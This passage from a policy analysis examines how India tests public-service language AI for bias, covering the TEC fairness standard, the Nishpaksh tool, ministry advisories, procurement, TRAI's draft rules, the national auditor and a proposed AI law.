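There is little sign that anyone has obtained a certificate. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes India's certification system as still "evolving" and says that developers who test their own systems generally do not certify them. It also reports proposals for university fairness laboratories, partly because universities are less likely to have commercial conflicts of interest. That advantage may not hold for speech recognition, since researchers at IIT Madras build some of the leading systems. A university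 should at least not audit systems that its own researchers built.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has funded Nishpaksh (Hindi for "impartial"), a tool that applies the standard. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) describe it in *Nishpaksh* as the first open-source tool to do so. A user rates the risk of bias in seven areas, from the data to human oversight, on a scale of one to five. The software then calculates the gaps between groups, with margins of error, and writes a report. Avinash Agarwal, a co-author of the paper, also helped devise the Fairness Score and worked on the standard at TEC, so a review by people who were not involved in any of this work would be useful.

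Such a review might start with the tool's published test. Prakash and colleagues used COMPAS, a set of American criminal records that researchers often use to study racial bias. It contains nothing about caste or Indian languages. They compared a "fair" model with one deliberately exposed to racial bias, and wrote that the fair model came closest to equal treatment. But in their table, the gap in favourable outcomes is 18.7 points for the fair model and 10.6 for the racially biased one. The fair model also does worse on the other four measures. Perhaps someone swapped two columns, or the columns refer to different characteristics.

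The paper also changes the Bias Index to measure each model's distance from the "fair" model instead of from zero. On the published figures, an exact copy of that model would get a perfect rating even though it would have the same 18.7-point gap. An agency should not rely on a rating from the tool until its developers have explained both points.

### Can the standard test a translator or chatbot?

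The standard covers tabular data and models trained on examples with known answers, but its measures can still be useful for other software that sorts people into two groups, such as West Bengal's name matching. In the six constituencies that Alt News examined, 57.8% of Muslims and 96.5% of Hindus were not under adjudication, a difference of 38.7 percentage points and a ratio of 0.60. Both the software and officials' decisions contributed to this gap, but the Election Commission could have made the same comparison on a trial batch of flags before sending any notices.

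A tester can also score each phone call as a success or failure, depending on whether the caller managed to register a complaint. In the invented pension helpline, 92% of Hindi calls and 76% of Maithili calls succeed. The ratio is 0.83, so the helpline satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though Maithili calls fail three times as often. The 16-point difference would exceed the 10-point tolerance that the 2022 paper suggests. When most people succeed, the ratio of success rates can hide a large gap in failure rates, so an agency should compare failure rates too.

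Translation is harder to reduce to yes or no. Native speakers can mark whether each translated sentence keeps its meaning, but a clumsy phrase and a pesticide dose ten times too high would each count as one failure. A chatbot's salary advice and an insulting story about Dalits don't fit a yes-or-no measure either, because the first is a number and the second is not a decision about anyone. The measures also compare a "privileged" group with an "unprivileged" one, which makes little sense for 22 languages unless the tester compares each of them with the best-served language. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a developer could manipulate the choice of groups. It also recommends checking each characteristic separately because combinations are difficult to test, so a gap that affects only Dalit women could go unnoticed.

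Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose extending the standard to images, text and large language models. One test they suggest measures how closely a model associates words for jobs with words for men and women. Another swaps "he" and "she" in the test sentences and checks whether the model still performs as well. Researchers in India have already used similar swaps for caste and religion, so the centre could build on that work. However, the word-association test requires access to the model's internal data, which a company selling a chatbot may refuse.

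The three proposed additions do not cover speech, so an extended standard could cover the chatbot behind a helpline but not the speech recogniser that got the caller's words wrong. Word error rates are easy to compare between groups, as Voice of India already does, but nobody has set a limit for an acceptable gap.

Other standards in preparation will probably not solve this soon. Agarwal and Nene report that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is drafting guidance that uses the Fairness Score and Bias Index to evaluate voice chatbots. But these ratings only combine gaps that a tester has already found a way to measure. In September 2025 the Bureau of Indian Standards circulated two international documents for adoption. *Draft IS/ISO/IEC TR 24027* (2025) concerns bias in AI-aided decisions, and *Draft IS/ISO/IEC TS 12791* (2025) covers ways of reducing bias, but only in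 models that predict a category or a number.

### Other checks on offer

The table compares the TEC standard with the other main proposals.

| Check | Who acts | What they examine | Are results public? | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEC standard (2023) | Any organisation that chooses to | Gaps between groups in a model's outcomes | Only if the organisation publishes them | No certificate; no penalty |
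| Tamil Nadu framework and scorecard (2020) | State departments | Six areas in the framework, including fairness and the digital divide, plus a separate scorecard | No completed scorecard seems to be public | Departments can decline to buy or release the system |
| MeitY advisory, March 1, 2024 | Online platforms | No set test | No | No release without permission |
| MeitY advisory, March 15, 2024 | Online platforms | No set test | Users see a warning | The platform may release the model with the warning |
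| IndiaAI tools | Developers and auditors who choose to | Depends on the tool | Depends on the user | Nothing automatic |
| Procurement conditions | The buyer and its supplier | Whatever the contract specifies | If the contract says so | Rejection, repairs or withheld payment |
| Community evaluations | Researchers, companies and local speakers | Whether answers are correct and acceptable locally | Often | Nothing, unless a buyer has agreed to act on them |
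| Delhi summit commitments (2026) | AI companies that joined | Performance in different languages and settings | No duty to publish announced | No penalty |

The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Safe & Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* (2020) sets out a framework for evaluating AI systems before the public uses them, which is the right time to do it. The framework covers transparency, accountability, protection against misuse, the digital divide, ethics and fairness, and adds a scorecard called DEEP-MAX. According to Inc42's *Blockchain This Week*, the state intended to score all AI systems this way. It also intended to use the framework when buying them, according to Tsaaro's *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical AI Policy 2020*.

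The section on the digital divide could be particularly useful for language AI. Most fairness measures compare people who appear in the data, so they miss a farmer who has never managed to use the helpline. A department that took this section seriously would have to look for people like her. But it is doubtful whether the policy changed much in practice. An order from the Government of Tamil Nadu (2024) still listed guidelines on bias and accountability among the things the state's AI programme needed to establish.

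### The permission rule that lasted two weeks

MeitY briefly took a much stricter approach. In an advisory on March 1, 2024, it told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to people in India, to label such models as possibly unreliable, and to report to the ministry within 15 days. The advisory came shortly after a public dispute over an answer Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Modi.

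Start-up founders objected that they could not wait for officials to approve every model. The minister of state for IT replied that the rule was aimed at large platforms, and on March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version no longer required permission or a report. Platforms could release an untested model if they labelled its output as possibly unreliable and informed users, for example through a pop-up. Both versions told platforms not to allow bias or discrimination, but neither explained how to test for it.

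The founders had a point, because the ministry had not said what evidence a company should submit, who would judge it or how long a decision would take. A careful developer could not have known whether it had done enough testing, and an official could have refused permission for political reasons. But the replacement leaves users to judge whether an answer is reliable. Someone calling a voice service on a basic phone cannot see a pop-up, and a Maithili speaker who reads that answers may be wrong still does not learn that errors are more common in Maithili.

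### Tools from the IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission, the central government's main AI programme, funds tools that could make testing easier. Nishpaksh is one of eight projects it selected in October 2024. Another is ParakhAI, a toolkit from the non-profit CivicDataLab for audits that involve the people affected. TEC and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham are working on a third, Track-LLM, for testing large language models. OpenGov Asia reports that TEC and the university have also agreed to develop fairness tools and a certification framework.

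This partnership might produce the test for chatbots that the standard lacks. Researchers at Amrita did most of the work on *RupeeBias*, the study of salary advice, and published its prompts. A state employment office could adapt the prompts by replacing software jobs with the jobs its users apply for. The mission pays for the tools but does not require any ministry to use them, even though MeitY runs both the mission and Bhashini. MeitY could easily set an example by testing Bhashini's most-used models and publishing the results by language.

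### Conditions in a public contract

A government can require tests from its suppliers without waiting for Parliament. Kerala's High Court already limits district courts to approved tools. Public bodies also have a precedent in website security, which designated agencies audit under established procedures. A contract could similarly require a fairness test before launch.

For a helpline, the contract could require the supplier to run the agency's recorded calls through the entire service and report failures by language, district and gender. It should set the largest acceptable gap in failure rates between groups before testing starts, because afterwards both the agency and the supplier will be tempted to choose a limit that the system meets. It could allow the agency to withhold part of the payment until the supplier fixes any failure, and require a new test whenever the supplier changes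 the model. The agency should also reserve the right to publish the results, because otherwise the supplier may call them a commercial secret when someone requests them under the right to information law.

Passing the test has to be a minimum condition for bidding or launch, because Indian public contracts often go to the lowest qualifying bidder. If testing were optional, a supplier that skipped it could offer a lower price. Small suppliers might struggle to pay for recordings in many languages, so the agency should pay for the test set and let every bidder use it, but keep part of it private, as Voice of India does.

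### Evaluations built with local speakers

A contract can require correct answers, but someone must decide what counts as correct or respectful in Bhojpuri. People who speak the language at home can judge this better than the supplier. In 2024 Microsoft researchers and Karya, an Indian company that pays people in rural and low-income communities for data work, collected about 90,000 human judgments of 30 models in ten Indian languages. They also had a language model judge the answers. It agreed with the human judges less when it scored answers one at a time than when it compared two answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. An agency that uses software to grade its chatbot could therefore get the least reliable grades in the languages where it most needs a check.

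Local speakers can also suggest questions that a developer would miss. The annotators for *FairI Tales* supplied stereotypes from their own parts of India, many of which an American company would not know to test for. But people in the same community disagree, and if an agency recruits ten of them through a village council, the group may include nobody from the caste that the village treats worst. The agency should recruit Dalit and Adivasi speakers separately, pay them, and let them record disagreements instead of averaging their scores.

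These evaluations have little effect if the agency asks for advice and then launches on a date it has already announced. It could agree in advance that certain failures in a language, such as wrong answers about eligibility in more than 5% of test calls, would delay the launch in that language.

### What companies promised in Delhi

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading AI companies agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as voluntary. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* lists Sarvam and Soket among the Indian companies that joined. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that one of the two commitments was to study how people use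 AI, so that governments have better evidence on jobs and skills. The other was to strengthen the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the second commitment "clear, albeit nonbinding" and the first of its kind, and credits years of research and advocacy for it. A company might satisfy the commitment by testing in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali but not Bhojpuri. The commitment may be useful mainly in negotiations. An official buying a chatbot can now ask a company that joined for its results in each language the state uses, and treat a refusal as a reason to choose another supplier.

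### Cost, delay and the case for compulsory tests

Software companies raised most of the arguments against compulsory testing while TEC was drafting its standard. In its comments on the draft, BSA (2023), which represents companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Adobe, supported checking for bias but wanted companies to assess themselves. It warned that prescriptive scoring would add cost and require "extremely complex compliance checks", and that assessments before release could keep products off the market. It also objected that the draft allowed sector regulators to make outside certification compulsory.

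BSA's most persuasive criticism concerns AI auditors, who had no professional body to train them or enforce ethical rules, so the quality of audits would vary, probably with their price. Outside auditors might also misuse sensitive personal data. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also finds no settled method for AI audits, although it notes that some other jurisdictions require assessments before release. A poor audit can do harm if an official treats the certificate as a reason to ignore complaints.

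nasscom (2023), the Indian IT industry's association, was friendlier to the standard. It agreed that the industry needed common measures and asked TEC to check the draft on government systems such as Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition at airports, and the software for assessing income tax. It also suggested labels that show a product's fairness score. A label with the failure rate in each language would tell a buyer more. In its 2022 comments, nasscom had objected that no Indian government body had an official definition of fairness. That makes it hard to write one rule for all software, but a pension office does not need a general definition to find out whether Maithili callers can register a complaint.

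BSA cited speech-to-text tools as an example of low-risk AI that should not face the same standards as AI in an operating theatre. But it also argued that risk depends on how people use a system, and by that reasoning speech-to-text is not always low-risk. A mistake in transcribing a shopping list does little harm, but in a courtroom the same software could omit the "not" from a witness's statement. Whether a test is compulsory should therefore depend on how the software is used. The requirement could cover public services where an error may deprive someone of a benefit, a vote or a fair hearing, and exempt low-risk uses such as shopping lists.

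The cost of testing such services looks manageable. Suppose a ministry tests a helpline in ten languages, with 100 men and 100 women in each, and spends 1,000 rupees per person on the caller and a reviewer. That comes to 2 million rupees, or about 0.13% of the 1.5 billion rupees budgeted for Bharat-VISTAAR in 2026–27. Testing by district or caste would cost several times more, but still far less than the service. A start-up selling a small tool to one town could not afford such testing, which is another reason for the agency to pay.

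Delay is a more serious objection, because people miss out on a service's benefits every month they wait for it. Farmers who speak Tamil are already waiting for Bharat-VISTAAR, and a slow certification office could keep them waiting longer. An agency can reduce the delay by launching in a few districts and testing the service there, with human operators taking over failed calls. It should not do this with software that flags voters or cancels ration cards, because people may lose their vote or their rations before anyone finds the fault.

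Voluntary testing fails where people most need it, because an agency that suspects its system works badly has every reason not to test it. The results that do get published will come from companies that are proud of them. The government's AI Governance Guidelines nevertheless put "innovation over restraint", according to the Press Information Bureau's summary. The shortage of qualified auditors is a weak reason to wait, since an agency can start by asking people who speak the language to call the service and counting how many get the right answer.

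## Oversight after release and the planned AI law

A helpline that passes its tests in March can fail in June because the supplier has replaced the model, or because callers have started asking about a new scheme. Someone then has to notice the problem and have the power to make the operator fix it. The Reserve Bank can do this for banks, and the telecom regulator may soon do it for phone companies, but no regulator has this role for ministries, police forces or election officials. India's AI policy does not create one. A new law could, but the government has missed its own deadline for starting the public consultation on it.

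### Seven principles and no new law

MeitY issued the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on November 5, 2025. According to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the ministry had received more than 2,500 comments on an earlier draft and appointed a second committee to review them and finish the text.

The committee set out seven principles: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability. It adapted them from a report on finance that a Reserve Bank of India committee had published three months earlier. Under the fairness principle, developers should design and test AI systems so that outcomes "do not discriminate against anyone, including those from marginalised communities". People should keep final control over AI "as far as possible", and users should get explanations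 to the extent technically feasible. An explanation would have been feasible in West Bengal, where the Election Commission could have printed the two spellings that did not match on each voter's notice.

"Innovation over restraint" means that responsible innovation should come before caution, all other things being equal, which they seldom are when an agency decides whether to launch a service. If a helpline works well in Hindi but badly in Maithili, one principle supports launching it and another supports waiting, and the committee does not rank the two.

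The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks. It preferred to have each sector's regulator oversee the uses of AI, rather than regulate the underlying technology. Companies would adopt standards and publish transparency reports voluntarily, and regulators might later make some of these measures compulsory. This plan works better for a bank than for a government helpline, because consumer law excludes free services. The main duties under the data protection law do not start until May 2027.

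The committee also recommends graded liability, in which an organisation's responsibility for harm depends on its role, the level of risk and whether it took proper care. In the example of the cotton grower and the wrong pesticide dose, the ministry would probably bear more responsibility than the developers of the translation model. But if everyone had tested carefully, each might owe the farmer very little for his lost crop. A law could make the ministry compensate him first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Guidelines cannot do this, because they do not change anyone's legal liability.

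### Advisers without power over ministries

The committee wanted three bodies to carry out its plan. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AI Safety Institute would do research, test systems and draft standards.

The institute already exists. The government announced it in January 2025 as a network of research institutions, and Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, credits it with giving the government technical expertise it had lacked two years earlier. It is less clear whether the other two bodies exist. In October 2026, IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) still described all three as proposals, which was out of date for the institute and may have been for the others.

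The Guidelines give none of the three bodies power over a ministry, even if all three are operating. The group coordinates, the committee and the institute advise, and enforcement stays with the sector regulators. The institute could offer to test Bharat-VISTAAR in Tamil, but it could not make the agriculture ministry accept the offer or publish the results.

The Guidelines are a policy document and cannot forbid anything by themselves, but the government has sometimes made them sound stricter than they are. In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) wrote that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". Two months later, the Bureau acknowledged in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) that the current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability".

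The Guidelines could still matter in court. Someone claiming indirect discrimination could point out that the government has recommended testing for it. The agency would then find it awkward to argue that such testing was unreasonable.

MeitY has proposed amending the rules for internet intermediaries, which are companies that carry or host other people's content. Intermediaries would have to follow the ministry's advisories and guidelines or risk losing their legal protection from liability for what users post, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Each advisory would have to be in writing and state its legal basis. The draft was open for comment until May 2026. The amendment would not apply to a ministry that runs a helpline.

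### Incidents that nobody reports

The committee recommended a national database of AI incidents so that regulators could learn from failures in different sectors. According to the Press Information Bureau's summary, the government would first prepare for the database, then start running it in the medium term. There is no public sign that it is running yet.

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which wrote the national fairness standard, had already circulated a draft standard in June 2025 for recording and reporting system failures, unexpected results and harmful automated decisions. Grover (2025) reports in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* that the government wanted public institutions to report incidents as well as companies and developers. That would be an advance on rules that cover only companies.

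*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, by CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, recommends standard definitions of AI incidents, risks and harms so that agencies describe the same fault in the same way. Otherwise, one agency might log a confused surname as a data-entry error and another as a wrong decision, and nobody would connect the two reports. The framework would classify each harm by features such as type, severity, scope and source.

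A severity scale works well for a wrongful refusal but could hide a gap in service between languages. If 1,000 Maithili speakers call the invented pension helpline each week, they will have 160 more failed calls than the same number of Hindi speakers would, or about 8,300 more a year. Each failed call looks trivial, so an official would probably never report one. The database should also accept reports of repeated failures, and an agency should have to report when one language's failure rate stays well above another's.

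People outside the agency also need a way to report problems. The committee wants organisations to offer accessible complaint channels, resolve complaints in good time and use them to improve their systems. The central government already has an online complaints portal, CPGRAMS. Officials who handle its complaints could tag those that may involve software and send them to the database, so a pensioner would not have to work out whether software caused the problem. Village offices could collect spoken complaints from people who cannot use the portal.

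### What banks and phone companies face

The Reserve Bank's committee, whose principles MeitY borrowed, published its report in August 2025. The committee's chair, Pushpak Bhattacharyya, is a language technology researcher at IIT Bombay. The committee recommended that financial firms adopt board-approved AI policies, audit their systems and report AI incidents, among other measures. It also suggested leniency for a first failure if the firm had taken proper precautions. Leniency might encourage firms to report failures, but a borrower whom the software wrongly rejected would still need a remedy.

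The report is advice to the Reserve Bank and does not itself bind banks. Older rules already give bank customers better protection than most users of public services have. Banks must give written reasons when they reject a loan application, and the Reserve Bank's ombudsman accepts written complaints in any language. The same woman may therefore get a clearer answer about a rejected loan than about a cancelled ration card.

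The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on October 30, 2026, for telecom companies that use AI in their networks or services. EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) reports that a designated officer would have to approve every AI system before use, and that companies would assess its impact before introducing or changing it. The duty to assess changes would help when a supplier replaces a model.

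The draft would require companies to check before use that a system "produces fair results" (Kumar, 2026, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*). Press accounts do not mention a fairness measure, a list of groups to compare or an acceptable gap between them. The regulator's stated concern is also partly with infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* describes bias as one of several risks to telecom infrastructure, alongside cyberattacks. A company could reasonably conclude that it should test its network software for bias but need not worry much about whether its voice menu understands Bhojpuri.

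The risk categories could reinforce this. Companies would class each system as high, medium or low risk, and Kumar says a chatbot for routine questions, for example, may fall into a lower category. But for a customer who cannot read, the voice service may be the only practical way to find out why her phone has stopped working. Companies should therefore consider what happens to customers when a system fails them, as well as what it does in a typical call.

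The audit requirements look weak. Each company would set up a committee under a senior executive to review its AI systems at least once a year, but press accounts mention no outside audit. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had called for more in September, saying that companies should keep logs of automated decisions and that human oversight and "auditability" would remain critical. He also warned about software that wrongly flags legitimate customers as harmful, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026).

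Companies would have to record all AI incidents and report the two most serious of four classes to TRAI. They would also have to keep a database of consumer complaints about harm from AI. But the draft does not define the four classes or set reporting deadlines. If TRAI defined severity only by the number of customers who lose service, a voice menu that fails speakers of one dialect would not appear in the reports.

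The draft would usefully make a company responsible for the results of any AI it uses, even if it bought the system from someone else. The rules would apparently also reach BSNL, the government-owned phone company, because they cover licensed operators. Sector rules can thus bind the State when it runs a regulated business, but they don't reach public services such as a pension office. Comments were due by November 27, but TRAI extended the consultation, which was still open in early December.

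### Could the national auditor check public AI?

Since no sector regulator covers ministries, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG) is the best-placed existing body to examine their software. The Constitution protects the CAG's independence by making the Auditor General as hard to remove as a Supreme Court judge. A 1971 law lets the CAG's staff demand records and question officials. They audit both central and state governments, so they could trace a fault from a Bhashini model to the state helpline that uses it.

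The CAG's performance audits examine whether a public programme achieves its aims at a reasonable cost, which is broad enough to cover language AI. If a ministry pays for a multilingual service that launches in only Hindi and English, auditors can ask what happened to the other languages. They could also have people call the service in each language and compare the results.

The office has audited a large matching system before. Its report on Aadhaar, which reached Parliament in April 2022, found that the authority running the scheme had cancelled more than 475,000 identity numbers as duplicates. It also criticised the authority for charging people to update biometric records that were faulty because of poor enrolment. These findings show that auditors can examine a technical system and how its errors affect the public. But the audit covered the years up to March 2019, and a three-year wait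 is too long for a voter who needs to be back on the roll before an election.

The CAG does not seem to have published an audit comparing how an AI system treats different castes, religions or language groups. In 2023, when India chaired the G20, the CAG made responsible AI one of two themes for the group's national auditors, but its own AI work has mostly been on tools for its staff. It could learn from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which in 2022 examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government used and found that six did not meet basic requirements. The auditors looked for bias, privacy and security problems, and checked whether officials had proper control over the software.

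Since September 2026 the CAG has also used a translation tool from Bhashini. Its staff therefore see the platform's mistakes firsthand, and they could start by recording every correction they make. Using the tool also gives the office a small stake in Bhashini's success. This conflict of interest is manageable, since government auditors use many government services, but the staff who rely on the tool should not audit it.

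The CAG reports to Parliament and the state legislatures, whose committees can question officials, but it cannot order a ministry to switch off a system or compensate anyone. It can examine what the Election Commission spent on software, but probably could not decide whether officials were right to delete a particular voter's name from the roll. Whether it can see a private supplier's test data may depend on the contract, so ministries should write that access into every contract for language AI.

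The CAG's office could also combine its technical work with local evidence. It helped develop the 2011 rules for social audits of the rural employment scheme. A public hearing like those held in social audits could establish whether SabhaSaar's minutes match what people remember saying. CAG staff could then compare the disputed passages with the recording and look for similar errors in other districts.

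### How the government changed its mind

In July 2023, TRAI recommended "immediately" creating an independent statutory authority to regulate the use of AI in every sector, according to PTI's *TRAI recommends framework to regulate AI development* (2023). The government did not create one and instead used advisories and rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000, including compulsory labels for deepfakes from February 2026. In November 2025, the Guidelines still described a separate law as unnecessary.

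The change came in July 2026, when S. Krishnan, the top official at MeitY, said that existing law had been adequate for the first problems with AI but that "we may need to make a new law". He was speaking at a cybersecurity event and gave no timetable (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

On October 8 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. He said its most important subject would be safety, and he spoke at length about deepfakes. He said the paper would also cover skills and ensuring that AI leaves nobody behind. He wanted a "techno-legal" solution, combining legal rules with technical tools, and said industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to IANS. On October 23 he said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation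 on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The consultation paper did not appear that month. On December 6, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. They may justify reconsidering rules for companies that build the most powerful models, but they are a poor reason to postpone rules for public services, because much simpler software can stop a family's rations or flag a voter whose father's name has two spellings.

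The paper's scope therefore matters more than its delay. If it deals only with deepfakes, cyberattacks and advanced models, Parliament could pass an AI law that does nothing for the people whom public systems fail. The minister's promise to leave nobody behind gives campaigners an opening to ask for more, but putting the main responsibility on industry suggests that the law may overlook public bodies such as the Election Commission, which sent the summonses in West Bengal.

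### What the law could require

Pattanaik argues for an AI Act that holds the State to the same standard as business. Pattanaik points out that most of India's rules on AI apply to platforms and private companies, and that one ministry issued most of them without a vote in Parliament. Such rules are easy to reverse. In March 2024, for example, MeitY dropped its permission requirement for untested models after two weeks.

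The op-ed begins with the widow who lost her food benefits under Telangana's Samagra Vedika system. It overstates the legal gap when it claims that no law required officials to reconsider her case, since administrative law imposes a duty of fair procedure. But that duty did little for families who waited years for a field check. A statute could set a deadline for a fresh decision and continue rations until then, so that families would not have to go to court.

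A law that held the State and companies to the same standard might also lower the standard for the State, which has stricter constitutional duties than companies do. A better law would set the same minimum for both and add duties for any organisation, public or private, that can take away something essential.

Canada and the European Union offer models for those extra duties. Canada requires federal departments to fill in a public impact assessment before they use software to make or support certain decisions about people. The answers put each system in one of four classes, and a person must make the final decision for systems in the highest two. The European Union's AI Act, whose risk-based design Pattanaik wants India to borrow, will require public bodies to register many high-risk systems and assess their effects on people's rights.

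The table sets out how such duties might work in India.

| Duty | What the agency would do | Where it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | List each system, its purpose, supplier and test results | Services such as Bharat-VISTAAR, which publish no results by language | Agencies may leave systems out |
| Impact assessment | Identify before launch who could lose what, and consult them | Village minutes in places where people speak Gondi | Agencies assess themselves |
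| Right to an explanation | Tell the person which record or rule led to the decision | Name matching for votes and rations | A caller whose call fails has no decision to ask about |
| Right to human review | Have someone with time and authority look again | Any decision that removes a benefit or right | Review becomes a formality when cases pile up |

A register would be the easiest to start. A journalist in Patna could see from it that three departments use the same speech recogniser, and then ask each for its results in Maithili. The right to information law already requires public authorities to publish much about how they work, so an agency could begin without a new statute. Police systems would be harder to include. The European law keeps law enforcement and migration entries out of the public part of its register, and Maharashtra's police would certainly ask for similar secrecy for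 their accent tool. Even then, the state could publish the tool's error rates without revealing how to evade it.

Impact assessments are better suited to service gaps, because the agency does not have to wait for someone to complain. For SabhaSaar, the ministry would have to list the languages that villagers speak at their assemblies, identify those the software cannot transcribe, and decide what the secretary should do where they are spoken. In a weak assessment, the ministry would just state that it had "considered linguistic diversity". To prevent that, the law could require assessments to name the groups at risk and let an outside body send back any that do not.

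The explanation can be short. A voter needs to see the old entry, the new entry and the rule that flagged them, but does not need to know how the name-matching software works. The data protection law gives no right to such an explanation, so an AI law would fill a gap.

Human review takes much longer. At ten minutes per case, the 700 judicial officers in West Bengal would have needed more than eight months of full-time work to review the 6 million cases, and they had seven weeks. A right to genuine review would limit how many people an agency can flag at once, which may be its greatest benefit. Under such a right, the Election Commission would have had to fix the obvious errors in its software first or start the revision much earlier.

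### The case for light regulation

The Guidelines set out the official case against heavy regulation. Multilingual voice-based AI services already help people who were shut out before, and burdensome rules could slow their spread while the industry is still young. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to respond as risks appear, which is harder once Parliament has fixed the details in a statute.

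The speed of change supports this argument. A law written around today's speech recognisers could be out of date within a year or two. A small company in Assam might also decide not to build one for Bodo if it first had to pay lawyers to classify its product. Indian agencies already enforce many laws badly. The data protection law still has no working enforcement body three years after Parliament passed it, and an AI law would not help anyone if its board also had no members.

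But these are mainly reasons not to burden developers. A ministry will not leave the market because it has to publish its failure rates, and a duty to explain a cancelled ration card does not go out of date when the model changes. India can regulate the building of AI lightly and still set strict rules for using it to decide who gets food or who can vote. Even the committee accepted that sensitive uses and vulnerable groups might call for additional obligations.

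A new law could also make matters worse. If it copied the data protection law's exemption for State agencies, the police and perhaps the election authorities could avoid the duties that people affected by their systems most need. Campaigners who want the same standard for the State and business should therefore check the law's exemptions before they consider its principles.

The government could begin without Parliament. Canada's rules are a directive to federal departments rather than a statute, and India's cabinet could similarly instruct central ministries to register their systems, test them in each language and explain adverse decisions. The instruction would not bind state governments, the High Courts or the Election Commission, and a later government could withdraw it. Binding them all would take legislation, which would have to leave the courts and the Commission enough independence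 to do their work.
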